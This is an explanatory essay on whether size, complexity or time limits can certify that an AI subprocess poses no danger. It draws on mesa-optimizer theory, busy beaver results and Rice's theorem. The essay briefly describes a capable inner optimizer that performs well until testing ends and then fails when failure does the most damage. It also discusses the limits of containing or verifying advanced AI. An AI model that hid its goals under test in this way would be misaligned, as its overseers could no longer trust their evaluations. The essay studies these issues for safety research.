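# Can program size or complexity bound the danger an AI subprocess poses?

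## What would it mean to certify that part of a program is harmless?

A subprocess is a part of a larger program that computes something the program uses. In older software, a programmer wrote each subprocess and could say what it was for. Engineers produce most subprocesses in AI systems by setting up a search, usually the training of a neural network, and keeping whatever scores well. A neural network is a large numerical formula with adjustable settings, and training gradually adjusts them until the outputs improve. Nobody writes the parts that form inside the network, and they are hard to understand afterwards. AI safety researchers have long worried that one of these parts might pursue goals of its own.

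One possible defence is to keep the parts of a program small. A ten-bit program surely cannot scheme, and perhaps neither can a thousand-bit program, a circuit with few enough gates, or a routine that has to answer within a millisecond. Whether any such limit guarantees that a part is harmless is partly a question about AI and partly one for the theory of computation, which has studied program length since the 1960s.

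### How a search can produce an agent nobody wrote

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, and the network it produces can be one too if it works by comparing plans. The paper calls such a network a "mesa-optimizer", and older texts call it a "daemon". A plainer name is "inner optimizer".

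Why would training build one? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose a task comes in N different situations, each needing its own policy, and measure effort in bits of selection, where picking the best out of 2^k options counts as k bits. The outer search has P bits to spend. It can tune the network's responses directly, but then it has to spread its bits over all N situations. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of choosing for itself, afresh, in whatever situation it meets. The selection behind each response then comes to

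(P − f(x)) / N + x

One more bit of inner choosing is therefore worthwhile whenever it uses up fewer than N bits of the outer search. This is almost certainly true with a billion situations, but may well not be with three. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the model's simplifications are questionable, but it is plausible that varied tasks favour networks that work things out on the spot.

Their other argument is that a preference for short programs can favour the kind of general program that a size limit is supposed to keep out. For a single long maze, a program that lists every turn is long, while a general routine for finding paths through mazes is short. A search that prefers short programs may therefore return the path-finder, which solves all mazes, even though the search trained on only one.

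An inner optimizer's objective need only agree with the training objective on the training examples. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it faces a maze with blue doors and some other red object. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a textbook-style paper from 2026, applies the same reasoning to the famous example of humans, whom evolution selected for leaving offspring but who act for pleasure, love and curiosity.

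This was theory in 2019, but two teams have since looked inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Neither network was given a planner or an explicit model of the game. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers on one network's internal activity and found that it formed routes for the boxes before moving them. Editing those routes steered its play. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced the mechanism in the weights of a network with the same design. Path segments grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and when a path reaches a dead end, a negative signal travels back along it and prunes it. Wiping the stored contents of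 the 59 channels that carry paths reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

This network also has something like its own scoring rule, which differs from the reward. Training subtracted 0.1 points per step, but the inner scores don't depend on path length. The network still tends to take short routes because they connect first. The mismatch is harmless in a network that only plays Sokoban. But Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic inner optimizers exist, which seems a fair reading under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

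Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described the general problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of open theoretical problems about reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. Any search over a space rich enough to contain agents may return one. Their imaginary reasoner, Emmy, therefore has to "figure out how to reason without spinning up intelligent subsystems", or else keep such subsystems weak, contained or fully aligned with her goals. Testing is of limited help, because a capable inner optimizer that understands its position has a reason to perform well until the tests are over and can wait to fail until failure would do the most damage.

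A size limit is meant to ensure that a subprocess is weak, and it is attractive because it does not depend on the subprocess behaving honestly under test. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, lists a similar approach among possible safeguards, which is to restrict the solution space so much that it cannot contain an optimizer, however hard anyone searches it. Its example is a three-layer network without loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons, which it says "will probably not erupt daemons", though that falls short of a guarantee.

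### Harmful agency

A working definition of harmful agency is choosing outputs across varied situations to bring about results that damage the people the system should serve. Most of the words in this definition are vague, and that affects what a size limit could achieve.

The term "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition, according to *The AI Agent Index* (2025). In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs to pursue it. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a choice the observer makes. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. The choice of boundary is a particular problem for measuring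 program size, because one can draw it around a whole network or only its last few layers, and the length of the subprocess changes accordingly.

Defining agency as inner search is also inadequate. Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes systems that try many options and keep the best from systems that steer by feedback along the one path they get. Its examples range from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs. A guided missile probably steers by fixed formulas without searching, so Hubinger and colleagues would not count it as an optimizer, yet it pursues its target quite effectively. The working definition above is therefore based on what a subprocess does, however it works internally, because inner optimizers are one worrying source of harmful agency among several.

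Many programs have agency but do no harm, as the Sokoban network shows. It is also easy to construct a harmful program that has no agency, such as a subprocess that controls a dam's floodgates and sends "open" whatever it reads. That takes only a few bits, so no useful size limit could exclude it; the remedy is to keep untrusted code away from floodgates. The phrase "across varied situations" is meant to set such cases aside, but it does so only roughly. A program that opens the gates only at night is hardly longer, yet it does choose in a minimal way. Anyone who wants a size limit has to say how much variety counts, and the limit will depend on the answer.

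### A test that is allowed to say "don't know"

A certificate is a check that answers "safe" or "don't know" and is never wrong when it answers "safe". The idea comes from a test that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for in *Nonperson Predicates*, which deals with a related problem. He worried that an AI trying to predict human beings might build models of them so detailed that the models were themselves people, and then delete millions of them. The test would return 1 for everything that is a person and either 0 or 1 for everything else, so a 0 would prove that something is not a person and a 1 would mean "don't know".

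This lopsidedness makes the request modest enough to consider. Using such a test doesn't require a full theory of consciousness, only enough of one to recognise some cases where consciousness is absent. Several tests can also be used together, since a 0 from any one of them is enough. Yudkowsky admitted to having no nontrivial example, and the trivial ones are useless, as *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015) illustrates with the rule "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person".

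A test for harmlessness is sound if everything it passes is safe, and complete if it passes everything that is safe. A certificate has to be sound. It need not be complete, but it does have to pass something worth running. A filter that is right 99.9% of the time would be excellent in most of engineering, but it is not enough here, because a search for programs that pass can find the filter's rare mistakes. Arbital's *Mindcrime* argues that if an AI is forbidden the direct ways of modelling people, the next best model it finds is unusually likely to be a person that the rule missed.

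The same article warns that no Turing-complete class of programs, meaning one that can express any computation, can be certified as a whole. Even gravity simulations can't be, because a large enough gravitational system could encode a computer that could run anything. A length limit helps here because only finitely many programs fit under it, though this leaves open whether those programs can call on larger ones supplied as data. A commenter on the article adds that the test must not itself run what it is screening for, a practical condition that applies equally to harm.

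Length is a syntactic property, meaning it depends only on a program's text, while harm is a semantic property, which depends on what the program computes. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide a nontrivial semantic property for every program, but it does not rule out a test that sometimes returns "don't know".

### Machines, circuits and what to count

Measuring a program requires a machine to run it on. The usual choice is the Turing machine, an imaginary device with a finite table of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. Turing argued that such machines can compute whatever a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other, given a suitable program as input, and some are very small. The other common model is the Boolean circuit, a loop-free network of logic gates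 with a fixed number of inputs. Its wiring determines what it computes, so it has no separate program.

In these models, one can limit the number of bits in a program as it stands, the number of gates in a circuit, running time, memory, or serial depth, which is the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied passes each observation through nine layers in sequence before it moves. Each layer does a great deal of arithmetic in parallel, so the network's serial depth is far smaller than its total work.

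A program can be small by one measure and large by another. In the maze example, the list of turns is long but quick to follow, while the path-finder is short but slow. The extreme case is a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for every input. It can be astronomically large, yet Hubinger and colleagues note that it can never be an inner optimizer. They suspect that penalizing length favours inner search and penalizing time discourages it, though whether the smallest circuit for a task can contain an agent is disputed.

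Program length has an obvious defect: anyone can pad a program. Description length removes the padding. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object x on a fixed universal machine U:

C_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where |p| is the length of p. It also goes by the name of Kolmogorov complexity, although, as Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, recounts, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each arrived at it independently between 1964 and 1966. A variant, conditional description length, lets the program consult some other object y free of charge:

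C_U(x|y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }

The variant C_U(x|y) suits a subprocess because a subprocess never runs alone. If y is the rest of a trained network, C_U(x|y) measures only what the subprocess adds to it.

Both numbers depend on U, and the invariance theorem limits how much. If U is universal in Solomonoff's sense, then for any other machine V there is a fixed string v, which Solomonoff called the "translation instructions", such that U given v followed by p does exactly what V does given p. Putting v in front of the shortest program for x on V therefore gives a program for x on U, so C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + |v|, where |v| is the same for every x. If V is also universal, the same argument gives a bound in the other direction, so switching between the two machines changes description length by at most a constant. In programming terms, the constant is roughly the length of an interpreter for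 one language written in the other.

### The shortest harmful program

The question can be stated exactly once we fix a universal machine U, an environment E in which programs read inputs and take actions, a time limit T, and a rule for which conduct counts as harmful agency. If any program does such harm in E within T steps, the shortest such program has some length n₀. Every program shorter than n₀ is safe by definition, so the test "answer 'safe' if the program has fewer than n₀ bits" is a sound certificate.

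That result is of little use by itself, because the argument doesn't give the value of n₀. To use the certificate, one needs at least a lower bound, a number m known to be no greater than n₀, and lower bounds are hard to establish. A single harmful program of 5,000 bits shows that n₀ is at most 5,000, but to show that n₀ is at least 5,000, one has to check that all 2^5000 − 1 shorter programs are harmless. With a time limit and an environment that a computer can simulate, one could in principle do this by running them all. There are about a trillion programs shorter than 40 bits, which is a large job but conceivable if each run is brief. There are about 10^30 shorter than 100 bits. The commenter on *Mindcrime* advised against running them all, though a sealed simulation is less risky when the concern is harm to people outside it.

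The threshold n₀ also has to be large enough to be useful. Let u be the length of the shortest program that does the subprocess's job. If u is at least n₀, the certificate covers no program that can do the job. Size limits are therefore useful only if the job takes fewer bits than harmful agency does. That seems quite likely for sorting a list or correcting spelling, but doubtful for planning, because a routine that searches for good plans can be short and needs very little code to specify what the plans are for.

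The threshold n₀ can also change with the choice of machine, but only by a bounded amount. As with description length, putting an interpreter in front of a harmful program for V makes it a harmful program for U, so the two thresholds differ by no more than the length of the longer interpreter. The interpreter also takes time to run, so T has to increase to cover it. Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) quote this remark in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, where they ask whether anyone can agree on a standard machine. A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters if n₀ is a million bits, but it could be as large as n₀ itself if n₀ is only a few hundred.

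A threshold in bits is meaningful only for a specified machine, and unreasonable machines can distort it much more than reasonable ones. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a universal machine that behaves like an ordinary one except that a certain very short program sets off a certain long one. If the long program is harmful, n₀ drops to almost nothing. A machine that ignores every program that does not begin with a million zeros is also universal, and its n₀ exceeds a million without anything becoming safer. Nobody has a neutral way to pick out the natural machines and exclude the rest. Müller (2006), in *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, tried weighting computers by how hard they are to emulate, on the idea that unnatural ones should be hard, and reached the conclusion in the title.

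The environment can shift n₀ even more, and no theorem limits the shift. If E contains a capable program that the subprocess can call, the shortest harmful program may be little more than the call and a few words of instruction. A subprocess inside a large trained network is in a similar position. Raising T can lower n₀ but never raise it, because any program that does harm within the old limit also does so within the new one, and slower programs may now have time to do harm too. A value of n₀ calculated for a bare machine with a short time limit may therefore be far too high for the system in which the subprocess will actually run, and a certificate based on it could declare a harmful subprocess harmless.

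## How much can a very short program do?

The threshold n₀ is the length of the shortest harmful program, and nobody has calculated it for any realistic setting. One place to start is with what very short programs can do. Mathematicians have searched for the smallest universal machines since the 1950s and for the longest-running short programs since 1962, and in both cases they have found that a few bytes can do a surprising amount.

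### Universal machines that fit in 23 bytes

A Turing machine's program is a table with one entry for each combination of state (the machine's current mode) and symbol (what the head is reading). Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The number of entries is the number of states times the number of symbols.

Claude Shannon showed that a universal Turing machine needs only two symbols if it has enough states, which raised the question of how small such a machine can be. *Universality and Almost Decidability*, by Calude and Desfontaines, names Marvin Minsky's machine with 7 states and 4 symbols and Yurii Rogozhin's with 4 states and 6 symbols as landmarks. *Four Small Universal Turing Machines*, by Neary and Woods (2009), added machines with 5 states and 5 symbols, 6 states and 4 symbols, 9 states and 3 symbols, and 15 states and 2 symbols.

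The 15-state machine has 30 table entries. Each has at most 61 options: 60 combinations of 2 symbols, 2 directions and 15 next states, plus halting. There are 61^30 possible tables, which is just under 2^178, so any of them can be written in 180 bits. This is about 23 bytes, the length of roughly four English words.

A table this small has no room for a general decoder. Minsky's machine and its successors instead run a tag system, a very simple method for rewriting a string of symbols. At each step, a tag system reads the first symbol, appends a word that depends on that symbol, and deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front. One can translate any Turing machine into a tag system, so a machine that can run every tag system is universal. The table only has to do the appending and deleting, because the rules that encode the program are on the tape. Whoever prepares the tape does the translation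 beforehand. Neary and Woods used their own variant, the bi-tag system.

For decades this translation seemed to require an exponential slowdown. Neary (2008) then showed that tag systems can simulate Turing machines in polynomial time, so Minsky's and Rogozhin's machines can too. The slowdown can still be very large. The 2009 machines need on the order of t^6 steps to simulate t steps, or about 10^36 steps for a program that runs for a million.

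In a survey of the field, Neary and Woods report proofs that no machine with 2 symbols and only 2 or 3 states is universal, assuming that one table entry is set aside for halting. The smallest two-symbol universal machine therefore has between 4 and 15 states. Woods and Neary (2015), in *Yurii Rogozhin's Contributions to the Field of Small Universal Turing Machines*, describe the field as a search for both the shortest universal programs and proofs that nothing below some threshold can behave in such a complicated way. A safety threshold needs that kind of proof, so it is encouraging that size alone can rule out universality. However, the largest machines these proofs rule out have only 3 states, and a 3-state table takes only 23 bits.

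### When the tape does part of the work

Much smaller machines are universal if the tape around the input can start with repeating words instead of blanks. In *Small Weakly Universal Turing Machines*, Neary and Woods let one word repeat forever to the left of the input and another to the right. They found universal machines with 6 states and 2 symbols, 3 states and 3 symbols, and 2 states and 4 symbols. By the same count as before, the 6-state machine takes 56 bits, or 7 bytes.

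All three machines imitate Rule 110, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and update together. A cell becomes 0 if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, or if it and both its neighbours are 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. The rule fits in one byte, yet Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation. His construction depends heavily on repeating patterns that stream in from both sides, one supplying timing signals and the other repeatedly supplying the rules of the simulated program. The machines can be so small because their tapes already hold infinitely many copies of the program.

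If the tape supplies less, the machine has to be bigger. The smallest table for a machine with repeated words on both sides of the tape has 8 entries. Woods and Neary (2009), in *Small Semi-Weakly Universal Turing Machines*, allowed a repeated word on one side only, and their smallest table has 20. Rogozhin's machine, which uses an ordinary tape, has 24.

Stephen Wolfram's 2-state, 3-symbol machine is smaller still. Its rule table has 6 entries, and there are about three million tables of that size, so 22 bits are enough to specify one. Wolfram conjectured that the machine was universal, and Alex Smith gave a proof in 2007. The proof starts the machine on an infinite, non-repeating pattern that a separate calculation has to produce. Critics questioned whether this should count as universality.

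A rule such as "anything under 60 bits is safe" therefore means little until we know whether the tape counts towards the 60 bits. John Tromp's universal machine makes the counting easier. Tromp writes programs in the lambda calculus, Alonzo Church's notation in which everything is a function, and encodes them in bits. The code 00 begins a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of 1s ending in 0 refers to a variable. An interpreter that reads a program from a stream of bits and runs it on the rest of the stream can be written in 232 bits (29 bytes). Anything else the interpreter uses has to arrive in that stream, so we can count it too.

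### Why universality alone is not dangerous

A universal machine can run a chess program, a spelling checker or a program that schemes against its users, but only if that program is on its tape. The relevant length is therefore that of the interpreter plus the program it interprets, and the 23 bytes of the Neary–Woods machine are only part of the total. The same applies to language models, which can also imitate a universal machine if they receive the right text.

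Universality is a poor warning sign. Spreadsheets and web browsers can run arbitrary programs, but people don't generally think of them as agents. A lookup table isn't universal, yet it could hold a harmful response for every situation it covers.

An attacker could write the program on the tape, a training process could find it, or the rest of the system could supply it. A slightly longer machine could also supply its own, by listing every possible program in order and running them in rotation. It would run one step of the first program, then another step of the first and one of the second, and so on. A few hundred bits are enough for this. The machine would eventually run every possible program, including all the harmful ones, for any number of steps.

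In practice, this machine poses little threat. It would start about 2^1000 other programs before reaching a particular 1,000-bit one, and it has no way to identify which are worth acting on. It would eventually reach every harmful program, but only the shortest in any realistic amount of time. The protection a length limit gives therefore depends partly on how long a short program can run.

### The busy beaver function

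Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver function in 1962. BB(n) is the greatest number of steps that a halting Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take from a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

The function nevertheless outgrows every function that a computer can calculate. To prove this, let f be any computable function. We can assume that f never decreases, because otherwise we could replace f(n) with the largest of f(0), f(1), …, f(n), which is also computable. For each number k, build a machine that does the following:

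- It writes k marks on the blank tape, using k states.
- It reads the marks, computes f(2k + 1), and then counts up to that number one step at a time before halting.

The second part needs some fixed number of states, c, which does not depend on k because k is already on the tape. The whole machine has k + c states and runs for more than f(2k + 1) steps. Once k is at least c, the machine has no more than 2k states, so

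BB(2k + 1) ≥ BB(2k) ≥ BB(k + c) > f(2k + 1) ≥ f(2k)

This covers both even and odd numbers, so BB(n) is greater than f(n) for every n from 2c onwards.

No formula that a computer could evaluate can turn a program's length into a limit on how long it can run before halting. If there were one, you could find out whether any program halts by running it for that long and checking whether it was still running. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also points out, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, that any fixed set of axioms can prove only finitely many values of BB.

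### Clearing every five-state machine

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a 5-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, bbchallenge, an online collaboration made up largely of amateurs, proved that no 5-state machine that halts runs longer. Their paper, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, was the first to establish a new value in over 40 years.

There are 21^10 possible 5-state tables, or about 17 trillion. The team avoided checking most of them by filling in each table only as its machine ran. When a machine reached an empty entry, they tried each way of filling it. They also skipped tables that differed only in the names of their states. According to Feedbagel's *Researchers Formally Verify Fifth Busy Beaver Value S(5) = 47,176,870*, this left 181,385,789 machines, and the proof settles whether each one halts. Coq, a program that checks every step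 of a mathematical argument, verified the result. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the collaboration's monthly bulletin, reports that volunteers finished translating the proof for another such checker, Lean, in July 2026, with Claude doing much of the work.

Running a machine can show that it halts, but not that it runs forever. To prove that a machine runs forever, the team used programs they call deciders. A typical decider looks for a simple description that fits the machine's starting position, still fits after any further step, and never fits a position in which the machine halts. If it finds one, the machine runs forever. If it doesn't, the question stays open and the team tries another decider. A decider can therefore certify that a machine runs forever, but not that it is safe.

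All the general methods failed on thirteen machines, each of which needed its own proof. The hardest were Skelet #1 and Skelet #17, which were also the last pieces of the Lean translation. Every 5-state table fits in 44 bits, less than 6 bytes, yet it took decades of work and those thirteen proofs to determine which of these programs halt when started on a blank tape.

### Six states

The next value is in a different league. Successive record-holders raised the lower bound on BB(6) from 436 steps in 1964 to more than 10^36,534 in 2010, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. By 2022 it was easier to give the bound as a tower of exponents. If 10↑↑k stands for a tower of k tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on), the bound that year was 10↑↑15. In June 2025, a contributor known as mxdys raised it to

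BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10

This expression reads from right to left. The value of a tower of about eight tens is the height of a second tower, and the second tower's value is the height of a third.

Six states can achieve this by repeating a simple operation many times, as the discussion beneath Aaronson's post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* explains. The 5-state champion multiplies a number by a constant, checks the remainder from a division, and halts or repeats depending on the result. The 2022 record-holder worked in much the same way but used exponentiation instead of multiplication, and the 2025 one builds a tower of exponents in each round. Adding in a loop gives multiplication, multiplying in a loop gives exponentiation, and each extra loop takes very little code. These machines spend their extremely long runs mostly counting.

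The exact value of BB(6) may be out of reach for a while because of a machine named Antihydra, which contributors identified in June 2024. It starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*, it halts if it ever counts more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

That almost certainly never happens. One can keep a score that goes up by 2 for each even number and down by 1 for each odd one. The machine halts if the score falls below zero. After the ten numbers above, the score is 11. If the numbers were odd or even at random, like coin flips, the score would rise by half a point per step on average, and the chance that it would ever fall by h points would be about 0.618^h. After a million steps, the score would be near 500,000, and the chance of halting after that would be less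 than 1 in 10^100,000. The bbchallenge contributors call such machines "probviously" non-halting, because the conclusion is obvious if one accepts the probabilities. But the sequence isn't random, and nobody has proved that it avoids a long enough run of odd numbers. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which concerns what happens when one repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd.

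Antihydra is one of many unresolved cases. BusyBeaverWiki counted 608 undecided 6-state machines on October 30, 2026, treating equivalent machines as one. The count was 1,214 at the end of February, according to the bulletin, and contributors credit AI systems with a good deal of the recent progress. Some of the undecided machines probably halt, but too late for anyone to find out by running them. The February count of undecided 7-state machines was over 18 million.

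### Programs whose behaviour depends on deep mathematics

Antihydra turned up during a search, but people can also build a short program around a chosen mathematical problem. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine can test the even numbers one at a time and halt if it finds an exception, so it halts only if the conjecture is false. Adam Yedidia's 2016 version had 4,888 states. In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a 21-state version that fits in 34 bytes.

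DeepMind also published a 95-state machine, about 200 bytes long, that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of primes, is false. We now know that the machine never halts, but establishing this took a major mathematical result, the proof of the hypothesis the following month. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic posted a proof that a computer can check, and that a draft of it in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages.

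This matters for safety because a programmer can replace the instruction "halt" with something harmful. A program that looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and opens a dam's floodgates when it finds one is safe forever if and only if the conjecture is true. Proving that *every* program of up to 34 bytes is safe forever would therefore require proving Goldbach's conjecture.

Standard mathematics cannot prove that some programs run forever, even though they do. Mathematicians usually take the axioms of ZFC set theory as their foundation, and nearly all ordinary mathematics follows from them. A program can list every theorem of ZFC and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, this program runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove it, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

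ZFC cannot prove the value of the corresponding busy beaver number, for the same reason. If the machine has n states and ZFC could prove the value of BB(n), it could also prove that the machine is still running after BB(n) steps. No n-state machine halts later than that, so ZFC would have proved that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZFC is consistent.

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit example of such a machine, with 7,910 states. It used a different statement that ZFC cannot settle, while later machines have mostly searched for contradictions directly. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* tracks the record for the smallest machine, which was broken four times in eleven days in October 2026. The sizes in the table below are calculated from the number of possible transition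 tables, as they were for the 15-state machine.

| States | Date | Found by | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | 29,600 bytes |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | 2,200 bytes |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | 1,800 bytes |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | 1,160 bytes |
| 335 | October 11, 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | 870 bytes |
| 254 | October 13, 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | 630 bytes |
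| 230 | October 19, 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | 570 bytes |
| 215 | October 21, 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | 520 bytes |

Part of the saving comes from better compilers, and part from theories that are easier to write down than ZFC but consistent only if ZFC is. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that the 230-state machine uses a theory that seems to need just one axiom scheme, a template for generating axioms. Claude helped write computer-checked proofs for the last three machines in the table. A 192-state machine followed in November, but it tests a weaker set theory called New Foundations. ZFC can prove that this machine never halts, so the record for ZFC is still 215.

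The true threshold is between 6 and 215 states. It is at least 6 because ZFC can prove the value of BB(5). Aaronson once conjectured it was at most 20. After the 2025 result on BB(6), he suggested it might be 7, 8 or 9, though he admitted he had no firm argument for the revision.

This doesn't rule out certificates in general, because a certificate scheme can return "don't know" for the 215-state machine and still be useful for other programs. A pure length limit can't make exceptions, since it passes every program below the limit. If the limit is justified by somebody having checked all those programs, it can't exceed the length of the shortest program that nobody can settle.

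### A civilization in fifteen states

If short programs can run for so long, they might do much more than count. In the 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagined a program of about 400 bits that simulates a universe with simple laws of physics on an unlimited tape. Life might evolve in that universe, followed by intelligence, science and a civilization spanning many galaxies. By the usual definition, that civilization and everything it learned would have a description length of at most about 400 bits. The program could even display questions in the inhabitants' sky, with instructions for how to reply.

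Yudkowsky thought 400 bits was too generous, and bet that there is "at least one up-arrow-sized hypergalactic civilization" inside a halting machine with 15 states "or something like that". "Up-arrow" refers to the notation for towers of exponents. With two symbols, a 15-state table takes 178 bits, the same as the Neary–Woods universal machine, but here the tape starts blank, so the machine has to generate everything itself.

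The bet is a conjecture. Nobody has exhibited such a machine, and Yudkowsky's argument for it mostly appeals to how strange the busy beaver numbers are. Later research supports only the part about running time. Six states are enough for a running time far beyond anything physical, and 14 are enough to exceed Graham's number, which is much too large to write even as a tower of towers. But the record-holders that people understand fill that time with nested loops and counters. A civilization needs something like a physics with stable structures that can copy themselves, and a long running time doesn't guarantee that. The conjecture isn't absurd, though, because Rule 110 shows that very simple rules can support complicated moving structures.

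Even if the claim is true, such a program would take too long to be a practical threat. The essay mentions an estimate that 10^44 creatures have lived on Earth. Suppose that evolving intelligence takes about that many, and that simulating each creature's entire life takes a single step, far fewer than it really would. A computer that performed 10^18 steps per second would still need more than 200 million times the age of the universe. A civilization of the size Yudkowsky had in mind would take incomparably longer.

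With unlimited time and memory, nothing known prevents a 400-bit program from containing minds far more capable than ours. The thought experiment therefore undermines the argument that a program's length limits how intelligent it can be. The essay also explains why those minds could be hard to find. The laws of physics may take only 500 bits to state, but specifying where the Earth is within everything they produce takes far more. Similarly, a short program might contain a brilliant mind, but finding it and using its answers might take many more bits. This gives some protection but no guarantee, because the program could instead broadcast its question to everyone, as in Yudkowsky's story, and wait for a reply.

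### How far checking one by one can go

People have determined whether each machine with up to 5 states (44 bits) halts, with no limit on its running time. At 6 states (56 bits), hundreds of cases are still open, and some look like serious mathematical problems. These results also cover only halting from a blank tape. Harmful agency depends on how a program behaves across varied situations, so a safety check would have to consider many starting tapes and answer a less clear-cut question than whether the program halts.

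A time limit makes the job much easier, because one can run each program and see what it does. Antihydra is then no longer a problem, and neither are the machines whose halting depends on Goldbach's conjecture or the consistency of ZFC. The remaining difficulty is that there are so many programs.

A million processors, each checking a million programs per second, could check every program shorter than 64 bits, or 8 bytes, in a year. Checking programs up to ten bits longer would take a thousand years. If the processors checked each program in a thousand different situations, the limit for one year would fall to about 54 bits.

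Cleverer enumeration helps only a little. The bbchallenge team's method cut 17 trillion tables down to 181 million, a saving of about 16 bits. If a safety check could save as much, a year's work would cover programs of up to 80 bits, or 10 bytes, testing each program in one situation. It would probably save less, because the method ignores table entries that a machine never uses, and varied inputs would make machines use more of those entries.

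A routine that sorts a list takes a couple of dozen bytes of machine code. Checking programs one at a time therefore becomes infeasible before they are long enough to do even the simplest useful jobs, and justifying a larger size limit would require an argument that covers many programs at once.

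## Can a test on a program's text settle whether it is harmful?

Instead of checking programs one at a time, one could use a general test that determines from a program's text what the program will do. Computability theory limits such tests, and several papers since 2021 have concluded that nobody can reliably contain or verify an advanced AI. But the theory rules out less than those papers suggest, and it hardly affects a test that only measures length. Gregory Chaitin's theorem about what anyone can prove about short programs is a bigger problem for limits on program length.

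### Rice's theorem

Every program computes a function from inputs to outputs, which is undefined on any input that makes the program run forever. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on this function, so two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. A semantic property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't.

Rice's theorem states that, for any nontrivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Rice (1953) stated the result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive".

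Take the property "emits a harmful output on at least one input", where a fixed list says which outputs are harmful. Suppose an algorithm called Harm could decide this for every program. We could then use it to solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program q halts on a given input w. To do so, we write a new program r that ignores its own input and does the following:

- It runs q on w and throws away the result.
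- It then outputs "open the floodgates", which is on the list.

If q halts on w, r produces a harmful output every time. If q runs forever, r never reaches its second step and outputs nothing. So r is harmful exactly when q halts on w, and we could find out whether q halts on w by giving Harm the text of r, without running r. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

The same construction works for every other nontrivial semantic property. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property (if it has the property, use the opposite property instead). Pick any program g that has the property, and let r run q on w and then do whatever g does. Then r has the property exactly when q halts on w.

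Rice's theorem covers harmful agency if the varied situations reach the program as inputs, because the property is then semantic. "Contains an inner optimizer" is not semantic, because a planner and an enormous lookup table can compute the same function. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't cover it, but the reduction used to prove the theorem still applies. If a program r runs a program q on input w and then starts a planner, deciding whether r ever plans is as hard as deciding whether q halts on w.

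### Tests that the theorem allows

The theorem rules out a test that is always right about every program, however long the program runs. Dropping any one of these requirements makes a test possible.

With a time limit, one can run the program on a given input and see what it does. "Emits a harmful output within a million steps" is not a semantic property, since a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. A program can read at most a million input symbols in that time, so checking whether it emits a harmful output on *any* input takes a finite, though extremely large, number of runs.

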